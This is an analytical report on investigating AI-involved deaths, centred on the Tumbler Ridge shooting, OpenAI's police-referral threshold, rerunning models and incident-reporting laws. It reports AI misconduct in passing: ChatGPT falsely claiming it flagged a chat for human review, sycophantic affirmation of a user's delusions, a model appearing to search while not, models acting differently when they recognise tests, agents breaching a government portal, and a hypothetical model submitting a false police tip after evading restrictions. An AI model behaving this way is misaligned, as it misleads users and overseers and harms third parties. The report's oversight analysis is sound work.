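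Five days later, survivors, relatives and the provincial government filed an amended complaint that quotes the logs. They allege that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave her practical advice and taught her how to avoid detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. The company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

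The inquest appears not to have begun by early December 2026. Mackin's (2026) *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* reported that its timing depended on the Coroners Service finishing its own investigation. Reports differ on whether it must also wait for the police. JURIST said that the criminal investigation does not limit the coroner, but Particle.news' *B.C. Orders Coroner's Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* said that the investigation and any prosecutions would determine the dates.

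When it begins, the inquest will have trouble getting evidence from OpenAI, which Baidwan has said he cannot compel to take part. It can probably get the chat logs, because the police have them, but it may never see the record of OpenAI's internal debate. The California court has trouble getting evidence from Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the police, mental health staff and school officials, and much of the evidence about causation, are in British Columbia and beyond that court's power to summon.

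### Who missed an opportunity at Tumbler Ridge

The table applies the four conditions for a missed opportunity to the main decisions before the attack, using information that was public by December 2026.

| Decision | Information | Power to act | Duty or accepted practice | Feasible step | Missed opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not report the first account | Yes, staff had read the messages | Yes | Disputed | Call the RCMP | Probably |
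| OpenAI did not find the second account | Perhaps in its data, but it says staff did not know | Yes | Yes, it already tried to keep banned users out | Better checks on new accounts | Possibly |
| Police returned the guns | Her illness, but not her messages | Limited by the court | Unclear | Oppose the petition, if they had grounds | Cannot tell |
| Health services did not keep her in hospital or treatment | Unclear | Only if she met the legal test | Unclear | Longer treatment or closer follow-up | Cannot tell |
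| Her family did not warn anyone of an attack | Probably her illness; unclear whether they knew of any plan | Yes | Yes, morally, if they knew | Call the police | No public evidence of one |

OpenAI could have reported the first account. It already referred some users to the police, and it contacted the RCMP after the attack.

Duty is the difficult condition to assess. OpenAI argues in court that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Giansante writes that no clear legal framework required AI companies to report such behaviour, though she regards this as Parliament's failure. But a missed opportunity requires only that accepted practice called for action. OpenAI employed people to decide when to call the police, so if the messages met the company's own threshold, its practice called for a report.

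If they did not, the panel should examine the threshold. The word "imminent" rules out someone who may attack in eight months, even though the police could do most with an early warning. Whoever chose the word may have had good reasons, such as sparing the police thousands of weak reports. The panel would need to know whether they considered slowly planned attacks and what they expected to happen in those cases.

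The public evidence fits both explanations. The lawsuits allege that trained investigators thought the threat was credible but others overruled them, which would be a failure to follow good advice. OpenAI's account, including its later claim that its new rules would have led to a referral, suggests that staff correctly applied a threshold that was too high. Someone at the company probably missed an opportunity in either case, but the two failures would need different remedies.

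The employees who wanted to call the police held that view eight months before the attack, so hindsight bias cannot explain it. Altman's apology is much weaker evidence because he wrote it knowing what had happened. But the employees' judgement deserves great weight only if they recommended reporting few accounts, such as three that month. If they recommended 3,000, it shows little about this account.

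The amended complaint alleges that she used her second account to tell ChatGPT that her earlier one had been deactivated for violent content. If so, OpenAI had this information in its data, though perhaps no employee read it. The distribution firm in the Southport case also stored a revealing list that nobody read. Its staff had no reason to look, but OpenAI did, because it was already trying to keep banned users out.

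The 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked, although a panel would need to know how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. But they also count against OpenAI, because they suggest that its systems identified something wrong with her prompts 1,800 times. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, and some may date from before the ban. If many came from the second account and concerned violence, it is hard to see why they did not lead to another human review.

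The police were not entirely free to keep the guns they had seized, because the owner had a legal right to apply to get them back, as Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer, told CJDC-TV. She also said it was unclear whose guns they were and whether they were the ones used in the attack. *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that in September the head of the RCMP was still withholding details of the firearms because of the investigation. Until those details are public, nobody outside the investigation can say whether returning the guns contributed to the attack.

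Health services are just as hard to judge. A lawyer explained in CKOM that British Columbia's law sets no limit on how long a hospital can detain a patient, as long as it keeps renewing the certificates. So doctors may have had the power to keep her longer, but only if she still met the legal test. The public does not know what she told them, how long she stayed or what treatment she was offered afterwards. As in the psychiatric homicide inquiries, a panel should ask whether she received good care for her illness as well as whether anyone could have foreseen an attack.

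Her mother was among the victims and cannot give her account. Police had visited the home repeatedly, so the family presumably knew that she was unwell, but that doesn't mean they knew she planned to kill people. The parents of the Southport attacker knew that he was collecting weapons and meant to attack someone, but no evidence has become public that this family knew anything comparable.

American prosecutors allege that someone else did know, and have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she exchanged messages with the attacker for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police, and that she kept to that agreement even after learning of the killings at the home. If that is true, she took part in the crime, and "missed opportunity" is the wrong term. Her alleged role also affects whether ChatGPT's help made a difference, because the attacker would have had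 another source of advice.

### Would a report to the police have averted the deaths?

If OpenAI had reported the attacker's messages to the RCMP in June 2025, the report would have gone to a force that already knew about her illness and had once taken guns from her home. An officer who read the messages alongside her police file would have had far more reason to act than OpenAI's reviewers, who had only the messages. The police could probably have found her quickly, because according to the amended complaint she had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people.

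The police would also have had eight months to act. They could have spoken to her family, asked for another mental health assessment, or checked whether she could get at any guns. Police said that her firearms licence had expired, probably in 2024, and that no guns were registered to her, so finding one in her possession could have given them grounds to take it. In February 2026, Global News described the seized guns as "recently returned". If they went back to the home after June 2025, a report from OpenAI could have given the police evidence to oppose the petition.

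But the police and hospitals had already tried some of these things. They had detained her, assessed her and removed guns, and the attack still happened. If OpenAI's description is right, the messages showed no credible or imminent plan, so officers might have found no grounds for an arrest. She could have told them she was writing fiction. A worried officer might have made one visit, recorded the conversation and closed the file, as police did more than once with the Southport attacker.

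Several things would therefore have had to go right. Suppose the police had to take the report seriously, then find a lawful way to remove the guns or get her into treatment, and the effect then had to last until February. If each of these three steps had the same chance of success given the ones before it, that chance would have to be about 80% for all three to probably succeed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). At 60% each, the overall chance would be only 22%. The true chance could be higher than that of any single sequence because the police could have tried more than one approach, but many of the approaches depended on the same officers taking the same report seriously.

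A report clearly had some chance of preventing the deaths, which would satisfy the test that American maternal death committees use. The public evidence does not show that a report would probably have prevented them. That could change if the inquest establishes where the guns came from, when she got them and how the local RCMP usually handled similar reports.

Better detection of the second account would have shown OpenAI that a user it had banned for violent content had come back and was still writing about violence, which is stronger evidence than the original messages. A report at that point would have left the police less time but given them a stronger reason to act quickly. Closing the account without reporting it would probably have achieved less. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT's updates in autumn 2025 she complained about the new version, wrote that she would use another AI model,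 and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Some of the later warning signs may therefore have been in conversations with other companies' AI models. According to the amended complaint, her last exchange with ChatGPT was on the day of the attack, when even an immediate alert might have come too late.

### Where to set the referral threshold

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argues that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and wants a national minimum. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and with health professionals, who have duties to report dangerous patients. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had a motive to stay silent, because a report would have meant handing over chat logs that exposed it to enormous liability. Even if that is false in this case, a company has some incentive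 not to call the police when its own product is part of the evidence, which is a good argument for letting someone else set the minimum.

But a lower threshold means many more reports about people who would never hurt anyone, because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider reviews 100,000 accounts a year for violent content and 10 of those users will attack someone.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Users reported | Future attackers among them | Share of reports that are right |
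|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 1 in 50 |
| Low | 20,000 | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

Lowering the threshold adds 19,800 reports and identifies four more attackers, or one for every 4,950 extra reports. If each report takes an officer five hours, the extra work is 99,000 hours a year, enough to occupy about 60 officers full-time. Many people would accept this much extra work to stop one attack like Tumbler Ridge, but the police would not stop all four attackers, and some of the officers' time would come from other urgent work.

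Mistaken reports also harm the people reported. Police may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of a frightened teenager who would never act on his violent thoughts. Some users would stop confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help, and others would move to products with less monitoring. Wider screening would also let strangers read more private conversations. Two ChatGPT users have already filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about this, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

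After the attack, Canada's AI minister and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to involve the police. This seems better than lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police, especially if the experts could check whether the police already had serious concerns about the user. Many people write violent things to a chatbot, but far fewer of them also live in a home where police have removed guns. Such checks would need strict privacy rules, because a history of mental illness alone is a poor reason to treat someone as dangerous.

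### Harmful actions by the system itself

Some AI systems can act on their own, for example by filling in forms on websites, so they can cause harm without a user acting on their output. Suppose a company is testing an AI model with access to the live internet, and the model submits a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a police website. Nobody at the company notices for several weeks.

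Only people at the company could have prevented the tip, by cutting off the model's access to live websites. Whether they missed an opportunity depends mainly on what they knew before the test. If earlier tests had shown the model submitting forms or getting round restrictions, they had good reason to block its access or to have someone check what it sent. If this was the first sign of the problem, the lack of a block may be only a modifiable factor.

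Preventability is much easier to judge here than in the Tumbler Ridge case. A model with no connection to the police website could not have sent the tip, and nobody has to guess how a teenager, a doctor or a court would have reacted. A safeguard such as an instruction not to submit forms is less certain to have worked, because the model might not have followed it. However, tests that block access to the live internet may reveal less about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

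The delay in detecting the tip was a separate failing. Faster detection could not have stopped the model from sending the tip, but it could have limited the damage if detectives had believed it. Without a correction from the company, they might have spent weeks on a false lead or questioned an innocent person.

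## Rerunning an AI system to test what would have changed

Investigators can give an AI model the same conversation again, change one safeguard and see whether the reply changes. By doing this hundreds of times, they can measure part of what would have happened if the safeguard had been different. A panel reviewing a nurse's decision not to call the police can't rerun that decision, so it can only estimate what would have happened if she had called.

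When someone claims that a better safeguard would have caught a case, they may be relying on any of three tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | Whether a changed safeguard would have changed the replies | The original model, its settings and the conversation | What the person would have done next |
| Running a detector over old transcripts | Whether and when an alarm would have gone off | The transcript, and transcripts from other users | Whether anyone would have acted on the alarm |
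| Applying a new policy to old facts | Whether staff would now report the case | What reviewers saw at the time, and the other cases they saw | Whether a report would have averted the harm |

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Engineers used this approach on cars before anyone applied it to chatbots. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in the part of Arizona where it operated, then simulated them with its own software driving (*Replaying real life*, 2021). It ran 91 simulations in all because it simulated many two-vehicle crashes twice, once with the software replacing the driver who started the crash and once with it replacing the driver who had to respond.

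*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) found that Waymo's software would have prevented every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and an estimated 82% when it replaced the driver who responded. Fatal crashes often begin with speeding, drinking or a missed red light, so a sober, law-abiding human would also have prevented many of the crashes in the first case.

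Waymo's later *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by rerunning some of the same crashes both with Waymo's software and with a model of an attentive human driver. The human model copied the software's driving up to the start of each conflict, so the two differed only in how they reacted to it. In 16 conflicts, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the human model cut it by 84%. Any attentive driver would therefore have provided most of the benefit. A panel that tests a chatbot should likewise compare it with competent practice and change one thing at a time.

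Rerunning an AI system is well suited to studying car crashes because they are over in seconds, so the other driver has little time to act differently. It is less suited to chatbot conversations, which can last for months and in which the user could respond to a changed reply in many ways.

### How to rerun a conversation

Investigators first restore the system as it was at the time of the incident. They need the exact model version, the provider's hidden instructions, anything the system had stored about the user from earlier chats, and any separate filters. A newer model is a poor substitute. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on the same self-harm prompts. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Using GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5 would therefore have more than doubled the estimated rate of harmful replies.

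Investigators then feed in the conversation, word for word, up to a decision point such as the user's first mention of suicide. The earlier messages matter as much as the last one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a test in which a model played a suicidal school principal. When the principal expressed only despair, the small model OLMo-3-7B urged him to talk to someone he trusted. When he expressed religious delusions in a comparable message, the same model endorsed his plan.

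Before changing anything, the investigators should rerun the system unchanged to check that they have restored it properly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI learned the value of this check when they used a similar method to forecast how often new models would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they cut off real ChatGPT conversations at a certain point and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

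The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done. Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product.

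A panel can make the same comparison in a single case. Suppose a chatbot offered no help on the night someone died, but offers it in 198 of 200 unchanged reruns. Either the original reply was a fluke or, more likely, something is missing from the restored system.

Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that the model recognises a test and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

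The investigators then collect many replies, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the true rate of some behaviour is 30%, an estimate from 10 replies could be off by 28 percentage points, but one from 200 replies will usually be within about 6 points. Next, they change one safeguard, collect the same number of replies and compare the two sets.

Investigators should decide what counts as a good reply before they read any. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the chatbot Grok gave a simulated suicidal teenager two crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Anyone counting replies that contain a crisis line would have scored that as a success. Graders should also not know which replies came from the changed system.

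Systems that act on their own are harder to rerun, because each step depends on the result of the last one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a case with the recorded results of each action from running it again on live systems, which may have changed since. In the invented case of the false police tip, investigators should not let the model use the real police website again. They could replay the recorded results instead, but only until the changed model does something the original did not, because there is no recorded result for that action.

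Williams and colleagues filled such gaps by having another model make up plausible results, with access to the original record and a copy of the code as it then stood. A checking model labeled the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. That result comes from coding work inside OpenAI, where the researchers had unusually complete records.

### From a better reply to a death averted

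Suppose a man tells a chatbot he wants to die. Reruns show that the original system gives a crisis response in 30% of its replies, and that a better safeguard would raise this to 90% (all figures here are invented). Suppose also that one in ten people in his position would act on a crisis response and live, and the others would die.

The safeguard triples the number of crisis responses, which raises the chance of averting his death from 3% (0.3 × 0.1) to 9% (0.9 × 0.1). With the safeguard, 91 of every 100 people like him would still die.

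Those 6 points measure the safeguard's benefit before anyone knows which reply the man will get. A panel can be more exact because the transcript shows which reply he got. Of 100 people like him, 70 would get no crisis response from the original system. If the safeguard never removes a crisis response that the original would have given, it adds one for 60 of those 70 people, and 6 of those 60 act on it.

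- If the man got no crisis response, the chance that the safeguard would have saved him is 6 in 70, or about 9%.
- If he did get one and died anyway, the safeguard would have made no difference at that point.

Even the 9% meets only the "some chance" test for preventability and falls far short of "more likely than not".

Reruns can measure the 30% and the 90% quite precisely, but they provide no evidence for the "one in ten", which affects the answer just as much. The safeguard adds 30 points if half of such people would act on a crisis response, but only 0.6 points if one in 100 would.

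The transcript may help refine this figure. If a user has already ignored many crisis responses, one in ten is probably too high for the next one, though a different step, such as alerting a parent, might have worked better. To estimate the figure for users in general, a provider could first introduce a new safeguard for a randomly chosen group, then compare how many people in each group later contacted a helpline.

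### What the person would have written next

If the chatbot had replied differently, the man's next message would probably have been different too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that a simulated conversation can open with the same user message as a real one and still diverge because the assistant's replies differ. Investigators can't reuse the man's real second message in the rerun, because he wrote it in answer to a different reply.

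A rerun is most reliable for testing a single reply. The panel can test several decision points, each with the real conversation that led up to it, but this may understate the effect of an early change, because a better reply in the first week might have prevented the conversation in the tenth.

Some researchers get around the problem by having a second model play the user. *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes how a team at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to worsen someone's condition. A team member with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility. Simulations like these can show how a chatbot tends to behave in long conversations, which is useful when the company's own data is unavailable.

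But simulated users don't behave much like real ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) lists typical faults, such as polishing a terse writer's messages, merging several follow-up questions into one, or ending the conversation immediately. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that fully simulated conversations differed from human ones. The researchers instead changed one human message at a time, kept everything before it fixed and looked only at the assistant's next reply. A simulated user's decision to phone a friend is very weak evidence that a particular man in crisis would have done so.

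### Running a detector over an old transcript

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcript, which is more than a million words long.

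Adler tested ChatGPT's side of the conversation with classifiers (programs that label messages) that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reported that these figures came from a sample of 200 messages.

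Adler said in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations. If it was, staff may have ignored their warnings; otherwise, a panel should ask why nobody had switched the classifiers on. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

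The 85% also needs to be compared with the rate in other users' conversations. If ChatGPT agreed with everyone that much in May 2025, the classifiers would have revealed a fault in the product but would not have identified Brooks as someone in trouble. OpenAI would then have needed to change the model rather than check on one user.

Some of Adler's most useful evidence came from Brooks's exchanges with OpenAI's support staff. Brooks repeatedly told them that he had been harmed, and according to Adler they sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. These exchanges are a more direct sign of a missed opportunity than any classifier score, because people at the company had the information in writing. ChatGPT also falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Investigators should check any such statement in a transcript against the company's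 records.

Detectors also make mistakes. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The model flagged 81 user messages as suicidal, and the researchers agreed with 69. It flagged 133 as violent, and they agreed with only 82, so nearly four in ten of those flags were wrong. The share of wrong flags would probably be higher among ordinary users, who presumably write fewer violent messages. The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages.

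Most flags can be wrong even if the detector is fairly accurate, as with screening psychiatric patients for violence. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both invented figures), only one flag in 17 would be right.

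Anyone can build a detector that catches a case they already know about. If a killer's account scores 62 out of 100 for danger, they can set the threshold at 60 and say the detector would have flagged it. That claim means little until they also say how many other accounts score above 60. For a fair test, investigators should choose the detector and its threshold before they examine the case, then run the detector on the known account and a random sample of accounts from the same months.

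### Applying a new policy to old facts

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shootings, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that under its revised rules the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police "if it were discovered today" (O'Leary, 2026). The new rules cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

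OpenAI was predicting what its own staff would decide, and it already knew that the user had killed eight people. A fairer test would have hidden the June 2025 file among other flagged accounts and asked outside reviewers to apply the new rules to them all. That test would have been easier to run in February 2026 than it is now, because the press had not yet published the user's conversations.

The claim also lacks a false alarm rate, because the letter did not give the number of other accounts that OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new rules. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and that he said Sam Altman had told him this was already under way. The reassessment could supply the missing number.

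Outsiders have had mixed success in checking OpenAI's account. Solomon told reporters that by April 2026 Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to all of the company's protocols and was working on a report (meadowlakeNOW, 2026). In October, British Columbia's privacy commissioner said that OpenAI had gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents about the shootings (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

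O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that this work began before the attack. If the new rules were also in force before the attack, staff could also have applied them to accounts they had recently banned and might have reported this one in time. Perhaps no accepted practice called for reopening old cases, but a panel should still find out when the rules changed and whether anyone suggested reviewing earlier bans.

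## How a review of an AI-involved incident could be run

To check OpenAI's account of what it knew before Tumbler Ridge, someone would have to demand the company's records, rerun its system, and compare the results with police and medical files. No existing body does all three. Lawmakers have mostly started with the easier step of requiring providers to report incidents.

### What the reporting laws cover

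*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official and independent schemes for handling AI incidents and finds that their definitions, monitoring and reporting forms do not match. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened. The paper also reviews the published policies of 11 developers, about half of which described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them. There is no agreement on whether one fault that hurts many users is one incident or many. If five coroners each investigated a death linked to the same version of a chatbot, each might treat it as an isolated case.

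The table gives the main reporting duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What providers must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including deaths | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 15 for most others | No. Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
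| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Yes, for models released since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | No. Starts in January 2027 |

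The European Commission's *AI Act* page on Article 73 gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the delay applies to incident reports.

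Even when all four duties apply, they will miss many of the deaths that people want someone to review. High-risk systems are mostly those used in fields such as policing, education, employment and border control, so Article 73 would not normally cover a general chatbot. Article 55 might. California's four kinds of incident are

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
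- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A suicide after months of conversation fits none of these. Tumbler Ridge, with 35 victims, probably doesn't either, because a risk is "catastrophic" under the statute only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

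A duty to report an incident also differs from a duty to investigate it. In a report, a company tells an authority what happened and what it thinks went wrong, whereas an investigator tests that explanation against evidence the company did not select. The EU does require providers to investigate serious incidents themselves, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report the result. The Commission's draft form includes root causes in the final report, but the provider supplies them.

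Providers also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. The company learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said it did not notify him until 10 September, in an email to a general government inbox (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A 15-day deadline running from the company's discovery would have shortened only the delay between discovery and notification.

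In October 2026 three American agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents overstep their controls during training and testing. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and look for root causes (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This comes closer to an investigation, but following the guidance is voluntary and the company still investigates itself.

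### Who should run the review

Coroners already investigate violent and unnatural deaths, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot was involved, and they can question a doctor, a police officer and an AI expert at the same public hearing. They can also move quickly when they choose to. JURIST reported that the Tumbler Ridge inquest will not have to wait in British Columbia's backlog. Their main weakness is that they have little power over foreign companies, as British Columbia's chief coroner has admitted. They also deal only with deaths, and most coroners would see too few AI cases to become good at investigating them.

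Existing death review panels could take on technical advisers. These panels are the best placed to judge what local services could have done. An adviser could tell them which records to ask for and explain what a transcript can and can't show. But an adviser wouldn't give a panel new legal powers, and the domestic abuse panels have none over AI providers. Advisers to separate panels might also find the same fault in the same model without learning of each other's findings.

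A regulator would have the expertise and the power to force a repair. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick, the office will receive serious incident reports from those providers, and the new law clarifies its powers to inspect them remotely and on site. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving one government agency access to everything it needs to find the root cause of an incident, and the power to make providers adopt the changes it recommends.

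Employees will be guarded with a regulator that can fine their company. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They found that systems rarely aim for both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. The European Commission nevertheless wants Article 73 to serve both. A regulator may also have to investigate its own conduct, for instance if it did nothing about an earlier report of the same fault.

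Aviation separates investigation from rule-making. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can go to the scene of a crash, read the flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff, but it cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes them afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

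Britain already has a law providing for this type of investigator, but only for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint inspectors to understand and reduce risks. They may not set out to establish blame. They can investigate incidents that could have caused damage, even if none occurred. They can demand information, forbid anyone to alter evidence, and search premises and seize material, normally with a warrant. Anyone who obstructs them can be imprisoned for up to two years, compared with the £1,000 fine for defying a coroner.

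These inspectors have no track record yet. An October 2024 copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on their purpose as not yet in force. *Beyond the green light* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government was still asking for evidence on how incident investigation should work. The inspectors will be civil servants who report to a minister, so they may be less independent than the NTSB.

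US Senator Ed Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. Johnson reports that the board would have five members, no more than three from one party, and could subpoena witnesses but not assign fault or liability. It would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses. Two months later, a bipartisan group also proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

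A dedicated investigator's main weakness is that it needs a new law and lasting political support. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's order for a cyber review board modelled on the NTSB. That board had no subpoena power, and the next administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress may not act quickly to replace it. At a hearing on 2 December 2026, members of a House subcommittee suggested that current law might be enough for AI-driven cyber threats (White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). The available models for such an investigator are also too narrow, since neither the British inspectors nor Markey's board would examine a suicide or a school shooting.

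A dedicated investigator still seems the best choice, provided that its remit covers deaths linked to chatbots. It could compel providers to cooperate, build up skill from one case to the next, and notice when separate deaths involve the same fault. Local panels know far more about hospitals and social services, so the investigator should not redo their work. The local panel or coroner would supply that part of the evidence, and the investigator would be responsible for the final report. If no one is responsible for it, each body will assume that another is dealing with the hard question, as the agencies did in Southport.

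Until such an investigator exists, a coroner who instructs an independent technical expert is probably the best substitute. This arrangement is much weaker, but it needs no new law.

### What starts a review, and who sits on it

To qualify for a full review, a case should involve a death or life-threatening injury, some evidence that an AI system's output, action or failure to act may have played a part, and a question that only the provider's records can answer. The last requirement excludes cases where someone happened to use a chatbot but it had no bearing on the harm. The investigator should also select a few near misses each year for comparison.

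Anyone should be able to notify the investigator, including relatives, coroners, police, doctors and the provider's own employees. If only providers could notify, the investigator would never hear about the cases they missed or preferred not to report. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite an emergency department study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, relatives and risk managers identified others.

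On the day of notification, the investigator should send the provider a preservation notice. Under the EU's draft guidance on Article 73, providers should not alter a system in ways that could affect the search for causes until they have informed the authorities, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That rule could delay an urgent repair, so if the system is still giving dangerous replies, the provider should save an exact copy and then repair the live version at once. Within a month, the investigator would decide whether to hold a full review, a short one or none, and give the family written reasons.

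A panel of five would be enough, with the investigator's staff doing the technical work. It needs an independent chair, someone who has built or tested AI systems but has no financial tie to the provider or its rivals, a specialist in the kind of harm that occurred, a practitioner from the main local service involved, and someone who has worked with bereaved families. Members should estimate preventability separately before they discuss the case. If preventability is as hard to judge in these cases as in hospital deaths, the average of five estimates would have a reliability of only 0.63, so the panel should publish the range of estimates as well as the average.

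### Powers, families and publication

The powers that the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives inspectors are a good starting point for an AI investigator. Inspectors can require police officers to hand over evidence and to let them interview a witness first, although ministers may make exceptions. An AI investigator would also need the power to make a provider rerun its system while the investigator's staff watch.

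None of this helps much if the provider's staff and computers are abroad. Aviation deals with this problem by treaty. When an aircraft crashes, the country where it was designed may send a representative and must supply relevant information on request. A similar agreement for AI would let a Canadian investigator ask an American counterpart for OpenAI's records. Without one, a government could require providers to cooperate as a condition of offering the service in its country. That threat is blunt, but it is stronger than a £1,000 penalty.

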